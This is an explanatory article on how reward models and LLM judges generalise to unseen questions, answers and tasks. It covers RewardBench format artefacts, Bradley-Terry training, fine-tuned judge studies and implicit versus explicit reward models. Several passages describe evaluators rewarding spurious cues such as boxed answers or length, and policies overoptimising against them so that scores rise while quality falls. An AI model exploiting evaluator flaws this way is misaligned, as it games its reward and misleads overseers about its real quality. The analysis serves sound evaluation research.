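# How Learned Reward Models and AI Evaluators Generalise to Unseen Task Instances

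## What reward models and evaluators are, and what counts as an unseen instance

A reward model is a trained model that gives a numerical score to an answer, an action or a state. Developers use the score in place of a human opinion because people cannot read every answer a language model produces during training. Reward models are one kind of evaluator, a term that covers any learned system that assesses an AI system's work. An evaluator learns from a limited set of examples, and its users then apply it to questions, answers and tasks outside that set.

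A geometry problem from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, shows how this can go wrong. A triangle ABC sits in a circle with AB as its diameter, the angle at A is 14 degrees, and the problem asks for the angle at B. The test set pairs the correct answer, 76 degrees, with an incorrect one, 90 degrees. Every correct mathematical answer in RewardBench has its result in a typeset box, and every incorrect one has it under the heading "Answer". Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. The share of mathematical pairs that a reward model ranked correctly could then fall from over 95% to 73%. Correct answers scored lower and incorrect answers scored higher, so the models had partly learned to reward the box.

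### What evaluators are for

Reward models are best known for their use in training. A language model, called the policy in this role, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second use, called best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes several answers to one question, and the user keeps the one with the highest score (Wu and colleagues used 64 answers per question). *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), adds a third use, filtering machine-written training data.

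Evaluators also measure finished systems. The usual evaluator for this is a judge, a language model that reads a question with one or more answers and gives a verdict in text. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes judges as the dominant approach to automated evaluation at scale.

The same fault in an evaluator does more harm in some of these uses than in others. In measurement, it misstates a system's quality. In best-of-n, it gives the user a worse answer. In training, it leads the policy to produce more of the kind of answer that the evaluator overrates.

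### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models for text learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two answers, y⁺ and y⁻, where a person or another model has marked y⁺ as better. Comparisons are popular because annotators can often say which of two answers is safer or more accurate, even when they could not say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

The reward model computes a score r(x, y) for each answer separately. To connect scores with comparisons, developers borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

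−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

When the two answers score equally, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If the better answer scores 3 points higher, the loss drops to about 0.05, and if it scores 3 points lower, the loss rises to about 3.05. Training therefore adjusts the model's parameters most for pairs it ranks wrongly and hardly at all for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score for one prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. If an answer to one question scores 4 and an answer to another scores 3, the first is not necessarily better. The training data constrain the score even less for answers unlike those in the training pairs.

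Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the evaluator ranks the better answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are, so a reward model's scores can change a good deal while its accuracy stays the same. This matters when a training algorithm uses the scores themselves.

### A number or a written verdict

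A scalar reward model is typically a language model with its text output replaced by a layer that produces one number. It is quick, and its scores can be reused, so ranking 64 answers takes 64 evaluations. A judge that compares answers two at a time would need 2,016 comparisons to cover every pair. It may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its verdict depending on which answer comes first. But the judge processes both answers together and can give reasons.

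Some judges are general language models instructed to evaluate answers. Others are trained to judge, and the literature calls these generative reward models. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one that compares two answers in four stages. It lists the differences between them and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, assesses both answers under each criterion, and then names a winner. It treats length and formatting as immaterial unless the prompt specifies them.

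A model that writes reasons for its verdict may not have based the verdict on them. Chen and colleagues describe how a model rewarded only for the correct final choice learns to predict the label from length or formatting, then writes plausible criteria to match. They instead give a reward only if the verdict is correct, and scale it by how well the listed differences and criteria match reference evidence. The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, a newer test that penalises sensitivity to style. ArmoRM, a scalar model of the same size, scored higher on RewardBench (90.4%) but much lower on RM-Bench (67.7%). The two models also differ in training data and base model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the output format. Theoretical work on how a score is read out addresses that question directly.

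### Unseen is not the same as out-of-distribution

A task instance is one concrete item to evaluate: a question with its answers, a workflow with its task, or a goal with a state or a recording. It is unseen if the evaluator's training data did not contain it, which is a weak condition. Suppose a team collects 100,000 preference pairs from the same annotators and language models, and sets 10,000 aside at random. Those 10,000 are unseen but in-distribution, because they resemble the training pairs as closely as the training pairs resemble each other.

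Out-of-distribution instances come from a different source than the training data, and the systematic difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift. "Out-of-distribution" describes a source more than any single item. Shifts also vary in degree. For example, a French translation of an English summary is closer to the original than a page of random words is. High accuracy on the 10,000 reserved pairs is evidence of how the model will do on further pairs from the same source. Zhao writes the expected error on a new source as the error on the old one plus a term for the change of source, and the reserved pairs provide no information about that term.

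Several things can change between training and use.

An instance can be unseen because the question is new. Even within one field, a question can count as new because it is harder. Liu and colleagues report that models trained to score individual steps in school and competition mathematics lose accuracy on harder problems at the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

The questions may stay the same while a new model answers them. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama models tend to write a few structured steps, while Qwen models write longer answers. A reward model trained on one style then has to score the other.

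An input's wording can change while its meaning stays the same, as when "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin" or a passage is translated into Spanish and back. Wu and colleagues applied 28 such alterations, some natural and some contrived, to the inputs of ten leading evaluators. The most accurate of the seven scalar models on the original inputs lost first place among them under 18 of the 28 alterations. Rewording the task can also change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept a robot's recording fixed and rephrased its goal. With the goal worded as "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and as "After picking radish, place in pink bowl", the same recording could receive a 1 and a 5 on a five-point scale. When the rephrasing turned an action into a description of the end state, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave both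 failing and successful scores to 30% of recordings. RoboReward-8B, a model trained to score robots, did so for 11.4%.

In a new domain, the subject matter is different. The survey cites an experiment in which a step-scoring model trained on mathematics generalised fairly well to physics and chemistry but much less well to psychology and history.

A new criterion changes which answer is better. One item in RewardBench asks for the passport number of the user's roofer, and the better answer is the refusal. An evaluator trained purely to favour answers that fulfil the request would prefer the other answer. Yet a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on open-ended conversations, without explicit safety examples, still ranked 84.6% of the safety pairs correctly.

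For robots, an unseen instance can also be a new physical task. A model that learned to score progress from recordings of objects being put into bowls may have to score towel folding, where progress looks different.

Finally, the answers may have been produced or selected using the evaluator's own scores. Best-of-n and training both search for high-scoring answers, and some of the answers they find score well for bad reasons. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example from best-of-n selection in which an elaborate step-by-step answer that was neither correct nor in the required format outscored a short, correct one. Such answers are more likely to turn up when there are more candidates. Unlike the other shifts, this one grows as the evaluator is used, and pushed far enough it leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the real quality falls.

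These categories overlap in practice, since a new domain usually brings new questions and often a new style of answer. In most of the cases above, the inputs look different but the rule for judging them stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. A new criterion changes the rule itself, which is called concept shift, and robustness to unfamiliar inputs won't supply a rule that the training data never expressed.

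### Why perfect training accuracy can hide the fault

A small calculation shows how a reward model can fit every training pair and still have learned the wrong thing. Let the score depend on two features of an answer, its quality and its length:

r = a × quality + b × length

In every training pair, the better answer is 1 higher in both quality and length, so its score is higher by a + b and the loss is −ln σ(a + b). The loss has the same slope in a and b because it depends only on their sum. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes each in proportion to its slope, so they rise by equal amounts at every step. If training stops at a = b = 1.5, the better answer scores 3 higher in every training pair, and training accuracy is 100%.

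In a new pair, the better answer leads by 1 in quality but is shorter by 2. The difference in scores is 1.5 × 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −1.5, so the model ranks the better answer lower and gives it only an 18% probability of being preferred. More training on the same training pairs widens this gap because it raises both weights together.

Other weights fit the training data equally well:

| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Lead of the better answer in training | Training loss | Lead on the new pair |
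|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.05 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | −6 |

The first model measures quality and the last measures only length, but they have the same accuracy and loss on every training pair. The same is true on held-out pairs from the same source, so a larger test set of that kind would not distinguish them. The training data do not determine which model is learned, a condition known as underdetermination, so the result depends on where gradient descent starts. The mathematical part of RewardBench had the same defect as a test. Correctness and the box always occurred together, so it was impossible to tell from an accuracy above 95% which of the two a model had used.

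Training data that separate quality from length remove the ambiguity. If the new pair is added to the training set in equal numbers, the first step of gradient descent raises the weight on quality and pushes the weight on length below zero. With long training, the ratio of the length weight to the quality weight approaches zero. Wu and colleagues instead penalised the reward model whenever it gave an answer and its paraphrase different scores. In the two-feature model, if a paraphrase changed length but preserved quality, this would directly penalise b, the weight on length. On the harder conversations in RewardBench, their method cut the average drop in accuracy on altered inputs from 16.6 points to 8.7, and most of those alterations were not paraphrases. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

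The calculation shows that a reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still have the fault. It doesn't prove anything about a particular real model, because real reward models have billions of parameters and no labelled "length" feature.

### An early measurement

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made one of the first attempts to measure these shifts separately for prompts and answers, in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a single reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, on human comparisons of summaries. They created the shift by machine translation into French, Spanish and German.

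| Prompt | Answers | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% |

Liu and colleagues repeat three of these figures in their survey but attribute the 65.69% to answers with randomly changed words. LeVine and colleagues reported that figure for translated answers. They tested random word changes in a separate experiment, inserting, deleting or replacing words with a chosen probability, and published the results as curves. They estimated that translation did about as much damage as altering 15% of the words.

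Guessing gives 50%, so the drop of 6.6 points is more serious than it looks. Translated answers removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, and translated prompts removed about 9%. Translation may also have blurred the difference between some pairs of summaries, in which case part of the loss comes from the test and not from the model.

LeVine and colleagues also compared the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its preferred answer, with how often it was right. The average gap between the two was 14.5% on English pairs and 20% with translated answers. Under mild changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was most overconfident on answers that still looked fairly familiar. Confidence fell to match accuracy only when the text was close to nonsense.

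This was one model on one task, and later experiments test newer models on a much wider range of instances. The difference between the results for prompts and answers still matters. Even when random words replaced the whole prompt, accuracy fell less than the experimenters had expected. A summary's quality depends on the text it summarises, so this may mean that the model's scores never depended much on that text, rather than that the model was robust.

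## Fine-tuned judges facing new questions and newer models' answers

LeVine and colleagues created their distribution shifts by machine translation. In ordinary use, shifts arise because people ask new questions and developers replace the model that answers them. Most of the evidence on how judges perform under these shifts comes from fine-tuned judges, which are fairly small language models trained further to compare or grade answers. Developers like them because they cost less than a large commercial model and can run privately.

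### Judges tied to one way of judging

By 2024, several fine-tuned judges had roughly matched GPT-4 on their own test sets. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tried four of them on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both.

On Prometheus's own test set, its grades correlated with the reference grades at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4 and about 0.4 for JudgeLM and PandaLM. On JudgeLM's test set, Prometheus had to choose between two answers and was right on 24.6% of items, while JudgeLM was right on 82.4%. Prometheus's accuracy rose to 54.2% when it graded the two answers separately and the grades were then compared, so much of its failure came from the unfamiliar format.

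New instructions had little effect either. Auto-J detected factual errors in question answering with 58.3% accuracy when the prompt described that task and 59.6% with its original general prompt. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into "task-specific classifiers". To support this, they trained a DeBERTa classifier, about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter judge, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, about a point below JudgeLM. The larger model's general language ability evidently helped little on that test set, though it might help more elsewhere.

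One remedy is to measure each judge's confidence and send the least confident half of its cases to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% of GPT-4 alone. It works only while a better judge is available for the difficult cases.

These experiments changed the form of the task, the questions and the answering models all at once, so they can't show how much each change mattered.

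### Separating the questions from the answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, kept the task fixed and varied the questions and responses. Their judges always receive a question Q and two responses, R₁ and R₂, and have to pick the correct response. The questions and responses come from separate distributions. Questions vary in subject and difficulty, while responses vary with the style, ability and quirks of the models that wrote them.

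The questions came from two sets with known answers. DeepScaleR contains about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and psychology. Nine language models answered each question 20 times and fell into a weak and a strong group by pass@1, the share of single attempts that were correct. On DeepScaleR, the weak models scored between 0.17 and 0.26 and the strong ones between 0.42 and 0.50. On MMLU-Pro, the ranges were 0.34 to 0.43 and 0.56 to 0.69. The weak group includes Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the strong group includes Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. The strong models are generally newer, so moving from weak to strong answers simulates the arrival of newer models.

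Each test item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. If the two came from different models, a judge could learn that answers in one model's style are usually right, much as the reward models in the geometry example partly learned to reward the box. The weak and strong sets also use the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain any gap in results between them.

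This pairing excludes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the remaining questions tend to be of medium difficulty for that model. Between 36% and 65% of DeepScaleR questions remained, depending on the model. Even the strong models solved at most half of DeepScaleR, so the results may not hold for models that solve nearly all of it.

Singh and colleagues trained judges from three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, and never gave a judge its own base model's answers. For training material, GPT-4o wrote several judgements of each pair, and the known answer showed which judgements were right. They used three training recipes:

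- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to reproduce the right judgements.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a right and a wrong judgement of the same pair and makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one.
- The combined recipe, SFT+DPO, adds the two losses with equal weight.

A judge trained on DeepScaleR saw 70,000 examples, and one trained on MMLU-Pro saw 10,000.

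All scores are for consistent accuracy, which means the judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25% on average, and always picking the first answer would score 0%. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28% on the strong models' answers to DeepScaleR questions, little better than random guessing, and Mistral-24B scored 38%.

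### The measures, with an example

Write Acc_e(J_t) for the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on answers of type t and tested on answers of type e, where each type is weak or strong. The main measures are differences between such accuracies:

- FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
- RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)
- BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
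- QuestionGen = accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on seen questions, with the same type of answer in training and testing

A seen question comes from the training data, but the test pairs it with newly sampled answers. The first three measures use unseen questions.

Take Ministral-8B, trained on DeepScaleR with SFT+DPO. Its consistent accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Judge trained on | Weak answers, unseen questions | Strong answers, unseen questions | Weak answers, seen questions | Strong answers, seen questions |
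|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answers | 56.72 | 53.26 | 61.39 | 56.41 |
| Strong answers | 58.82 | 60.86 | 62.25 | 67.30 |

The judge trained on weak models' answers scored 56.72 on weak answers and 53.26 on strong ones, a FutureProof of −3.46. Training on strong answers instead raised the score on strong answers to 60.86, a RefreshAdvantage of 7.60. In this case the newer judge was also better on the old answers, scoring 58.82 against 56.72, a BackCompatibility of 2.10. Both judges did worse on new questions than on those seen in training, with a QuestionGen of −4.67 (56.72 − 61.39) for the judge trained on weak answers and −6.44 (60.86 − 67.30) for the judge trained on strong answers.

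Three base models and three recipes give nine such cases on DeepScaleR. On MMLU-Pro there are six, because the published accuracies cover only the two Mistral models. The ranges, in percentage points, are:

| Measure | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | 0.3 to 7.6 | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to 2.1 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
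| QuestionGen | −10.2 to 0.6 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

Every FutureProof value was negative, and every RefreshAdvantage value was positive. Some of these values are too small to tell us much, because each test set has about 2,500 pairs, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point for a single accuracy and about 1.4 points for a difference between two test sets. The nine cases also share most of their test pairs, so their nine negative values are weaker evidence than nine negative values from separate experiments.

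Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO and conclude that larger judges benefit more from fresh data. But their raw accuracies show a gain of 4.4 points for that judge. The Ministral-8B judge in the example gained 7.6 points, and the largest gain under DPO alone was 7.0 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracies therefore don't support the conclusion about size.

### Harder answers or outdated training data

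A negative FutureProof score may mean that the judge's training data is out of date or that strong models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. The metric does not separate these causes because it compares one judge's performance on two different sets of answers.

The base models serve as a control because they had no training on weak models' answers that could become outdated. On DeepScaleR, they also did worse on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers, by 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points. Their average loss was 3.5 points, close to the fine-tuned judges' 3.6. On MMLU-Pro, the two base models lost 1.3 and 1.4 points, more than the fine-tuned judges' average of 0.9. FutureProof alone is therefore poor evidence that a judge's training is out of date.

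*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares five authors with that study, found a similar pattern. It tested how well 14 open models and GPT-4o, without special training for the task, could judge whether single solutions were correct. As the answering model became stronger, the verifiers rejected a substantially smaller share of wrong solutions and accepted only a slightly larger share of correct ones. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B shrank by 75.7%, because the weaker model's errors were easier to remove.

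The strength of the model being judged may not have the same effect in every field. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges validated on one model's answers did worse on other models' answers, and that smaller models' answers were slightly harder to assess.

RefreshAdvantage separates the effect of outdated training from the effect of answer difficulty by comparing two judges on the same strong answers. It averages 4.1 points on DeepScaleR.

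The remaining possible explanation is that strong answers are better training data in general. If so, the judge trained on them should gain about as much on weak answers as on strong ones. BackCompatibility measures the gain on weak answers. On DeepScaleR it averages −1.1 points, so the benefit there was specific to the type of answer in the training data. On MMLU-Pro it averages 0.7 points, compared with a RefreshAdvantage of 2.7, so about a quarter of the gain there may reflect generally better training.

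The reverse test also suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In eight of the nine DeepScaleR cases, judges trained on strong answers scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones. On average, they lost 1.6 points on weak answers. Suppose difficulty lowers scores on strong answers by d points, and a mismatch between training and test answers lowers scores by m points. The loss is then d + m = 3.6 from weak to strong and m − d = 1.6 from strong to weak, so m = 2.6 and d = 1.0. Both causes seem to be real, but the split is rough because it assumes that difficulty affects both judges equally, and because the untrained models lost much more than the one point it attributes to difficulty.

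Neither loss is large compared with the gain from training at all. On strong answers to DeepScaleR questions, Mistral-24B scored 38.0% untrained, 65.4% after DPO on weak answers and 69.7% after DPO on strong ones. Training on the outdated, weak answers therefore raised the score by about 27 points, compared with about 32 for the strong ones. Some of that improvement may come from giving the same verdict whichever answer comes first, since consistent accuracy rewards this as well as better judgement.

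### What an advantage on seen questions can mean

The drops on unseen questions were often larger than those on new models' answers. On DeepScaleR, 17 of 18 comparisons showed a drop. The drops were usually smallest with SFT and largest for Mistral-24B. With SFT+DPO on strong answers, Mistral-24B fell from 81.3% on seen questions to 71.1% on unseen ones. On MMLU-Pro, all 12 comparisons showed a drop.

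Easier seen questions are unlikely to explain the judge's drops in accuracy from seen to unseen questions on DeepScaleR, because the untrained models' accuracy changed by only −1.7 to +0.4 points. On MMLU-Pro, their accuracy changed by −1.4 to +0.2 points, so easier seen questions could account for much of the smallest drops. The judge also can't have relied on recognising the exact text of an answer from training, because the test uses new answers.

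The judge may still have remembered the result. Suppose the better answer to a question in training always ended with the result 34. A judge that remembers this can pick any new answer with that result without checking the reasoning. The experiment can't distinguish this from a real improvement in judging answers to that question.

The raw accuracies give partial evidence about whether judges remember a question's result. Such memory should help no matter which model wrote the answers. When Mistral-24B was trained with DPO on weak answers, its advantage on seen questions was 8.0 points for weak answers and 6.8 points for strong ones, which fits memory of the result. For Ministral-8B, the same advantage fell from 4.6 points for weak answers to 0.7 for strong ones, which doesn't fit.

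The study does not include two direct tests. One would change a number in each seen question so that the correct result changes too. The other would pair two solutions that reach the same correct result, but only one by valid reasoning.

Singh and colleagues suggest exposing judges to the questions they are likely to evaluate. If the advantage comes from memorised results, this would raise scores on a fixed set of questions, where an answer key would be simpler, but it would not help with questions that nobody has asked yet.

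### Keeping the judge current

Training a new judge for every generation of models is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried continual training. They took the three judges already trained with DPO on weak answers to DeepScaleR questions and gave them one more pass through the data, this time with strong answers. This took about 1,000 update steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge. The consistent accuracies on unseen questions, in per cent, were:

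| Base model | Strong answers: old judge | Strong answers: updated judge | Strong answers: new judge | Weak answers: old judge | Weak answers: updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 66.8 |

They report that continual training improved FutureProof for all three judges and, for the two Mistral models, almost removed the advantage of a new judge. The accuracies support only the first claim, because new judges still scored 4.3 and 3.7 points higher than the updated ones for the Mistral models.

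Even the first claim needs care, because FutureProof is accuracy on strong answers minus accuracy on weak ones. It therefore also improves when a judge gets worse on weak answers. Ministral-8B's score improved this way, while its accuracy on strong answers stayed the same. Only Llama-3.1-8B improved on both types of answer.

These results come from a setting that keeps the judge close to its starting point. A looser setting raised Llama-3.1-8B to 38.4% on strong answers but lowered Ministral-8B to 53.1% and Mistral-24B to 62.4%. A longer second stage might do better, since the updated judges were trained on far fewer strong answers than the new judges were.

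In a more recent experiment, reported in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge and measured the effect on the policy. They trained the judge on-policy, meaning on answers from the policy it would later score. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the judge was Qwen3-32B, which reasons in text before giving a score.

In the first stage, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of a set of problems whose results are hard to check by rule. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The judge then trained by reinforcement learning on a balanced set of 18,774 examples, with a reward of 1 whenever its score matched the label. In the second stage, the policy trained on 3,000 further problems, with the judge's scores as its reward, and the judge scored without reference answers.

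For comparison, Aggarwal and colleagues trained two other judges from the same 32-billion-parameter model, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen3-8B. They also prompted the model to act as a judge without further training. The table gives the policy's average score on five sets of competition problems after training with each judge. The last column leaves out one set, HMMT 2024.

| Judge's training data | Average of five sets | Average without HMMT 2024 |
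|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Answers from Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Answers from the policy, Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 | 45.9 |

Before training, the policy averaged 35.2 on the five sets. The judge trained on the policy's own answers did best, but its 1.5-point lead over the untrained judge comes mostly from HMMT 2024. Without that set, it leads the untrained judge by 0.3 points and the two judges trained on other models' answers by 1.3 points. The experiment therefore supports training a judge on the policy's own answers rather than another model's more strongly than it supports training a judge at all. The table also reports only one policy per judge, so chance differences between training runs could have affected these leads.

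All three trained judges had improved on held-out answers from their own sources. A developer who checked only those results would have approved all three, including the two that turned out slightly less useful to the policy than the untrained model.

Outdated data was far more useful in Singh and colleagues' experiments, where training on the wrong type of answer still beat no training by a wide margin. Their judges were close to chance accuracy before training, whereas Qwen3-32B was already a capable judge, so the benefit of training it may have been too small to outweigh the mismatch. The two experiments also measured different things, the judge's accuracy in one and the policy's later performance in the other.

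Training a judge on the current policy's answers doesn't help if the judge is too weak to assess them. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained to judge its own answers, the policy averaged 37.8, compared with 38.8 when the same small model judged with a prompt alone. The method also needs new labels from a stronger model for every new policy.

On-policy training doesn't keep the judge matched to the policy for long. The judge was trained on the initial policy's answers, then stayed fixed for up to 1,000 update steps while the policy changed.

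## Two reward models that differ only in how the score is read out

How well a reward model copes with unfamiliar answers depends partly on how it computes the score. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two types of reward model that start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The two types differ only in how they turn the network's output into a score. After training on chat data, one type ranked 68.7% of reworded answer pairs correctly and the other 57.9%.

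### Explicit and implicit reward models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its network encodes the text so far as a hidden representation, a vector h. A matrix with one row per vocabulary token converts h into probabilities for the next token. The inner product of a token's row with h (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is that token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

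An explicit reward model drops this matrix and learns a single vector u, called a linear head. Its score for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the hidden representation of the prompt and the complete answer. This is the usual design of a scalar reward model.

An implicit reward model keeps the matrix and has no separate head. Its score measures how much training has changed the answer's probability:

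r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model (normally a copy from before training), and β is a positive constant. If training doubles an answer's probability, its score is β ln 2, or about 0.69β, however likely the answer was to begin with.

The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods used on the judges above. Its derivation starts from the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from π_ref. This policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives the formula above plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Every model trained with DPO is therefore also a reward model, without further training.

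The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the implicit score is a sum over the answer's tokens. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models on diverse preferences, computes it by adding up the change in log-probability at each token. *RewardBench* (2024), which introduced the test set of that name, reports clear drops in accuracy for ten DPO models when they are scored without their reference models.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found that implicit models generalise less well to new data. On test pairs from the training source, the two types were about even, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit models trailed by 3% on average and 7% at most. However, Lin, Seto and colleagues trained the two types with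 different learning rates and for different numbers of passes through the data. Razin and colleagues removed those differences and checked that both types fitted the training pairs about equally well.

### One training step in the explicit model

To find out where the gap comes from, Razin and colleagues calculated how training on one pair changes the score of an answer outside the training data. They assumed that training changes only the final step and not the hidden representations, so in the explicit model only u changes.

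Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the representations of the better and the worse training answer. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to u is −g(h⁺ − h⁻), where g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes u to

u + ηg(h⁺ − h⁻)

An unseen answer with representation h̄ had the score u · h̄ before the step. Its score changes by

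Δr = ηg × h̄ · (h⁺ − h⁻)

The score rises if h̄ lies closer in direction to the better answer than to the worse one, and falls in the opposite case.

Suppose that representations have only two coordinates, with h⁺ = (1, 1) and h⁻ = (−1, 0), so that h⁺ − h⁻ = (2, 1). The head starts at u = (0, 0), which makes every score 0 and g = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the factor ηg is 0.05, and one step gives these scores:

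| Answer | Representation | Inner product with (2, 1) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training answer | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.15 |
| Worse training answer | (−1, 0) | −2 | −0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the better answer | (0.8, −0.5) | 1.1 | 0.055 |
| Paraphrase of the worse answer | (−0.7, 0.9) | −0.5 | −0.025 |
| Another good answer | (0.1, −1) | −0.8 | −0.04 |

The step separates the two paraphrases correctly although neither was in the training data. Their wording affects the calculation only through their representations, so a paraphrase's score can still rise even if its words are entirely different. The good answer in the last row ends up below the paraphrase of the bad answer because its representation points the wrong way. An explicit model generalises only as well as its representations allow, which is why some training methods try to control how those representations change.

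### Why the implicit model depends on exact tokens

In the implicit model, fixed representations mean that only the token matrix learns. Take a prompt that asks for agreement and has four possible one-token answers, "yes", "sure", "no" and "nope". The training pair marks "yes" as better than "no". A gradient step then changes only the matrix rows for "yes" and "no". Suppose it raises the logit of "yes" by 0.5 and lowers that of "no" by 0.5, a far larger step than a real one. The four probabilities must still add up to 100%, so all of them change:

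| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 40% | 57.8% | 0.37β |
| sure | 20% | 17.5% | −0.13β |
| no | 30% | 15.9% | −0.63β |
| nope | 10% | 8.8% | −0.13β |

"Sure" means the same as "yes", but its score has fallen. Its score equals that of "nope" because both tokens lost the same fraction of their probability. For a small step, the score of every token outside the training pair changes by an amount proportional to π(no) − π(yes). Once "yes" is more probable than "no", each step on this pair lowers the scores of all other tokens by the same amount.

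Longer answers need a longer formula. It compares every token of the unseen answer, at position k, with every token of each training answer, at position l:

Δr ≈ ηgβ² [Σ ρ(k, l; y⁺) h̄ₖ · h⁺ₗ − Σ ρ(k, l; y⁻) h̄ₖ · h⁻ₗ]

Both sums run over all pairs of positions. The vectors h̄ₖ, h⁺ₗ and h⁻ₗ are now the representations of the prompt and the part of the answer before the token in question. The explicit formula has nothing like the coefficient ρ, which lies between −2 and 2:

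ρ = (1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p − q + s

Here p is the probability of the unseen answer's token in the training answer's context, q is the probability of the training token in the unseen answer's context, and s measures how similar the next-token predictions are in the two contexts.

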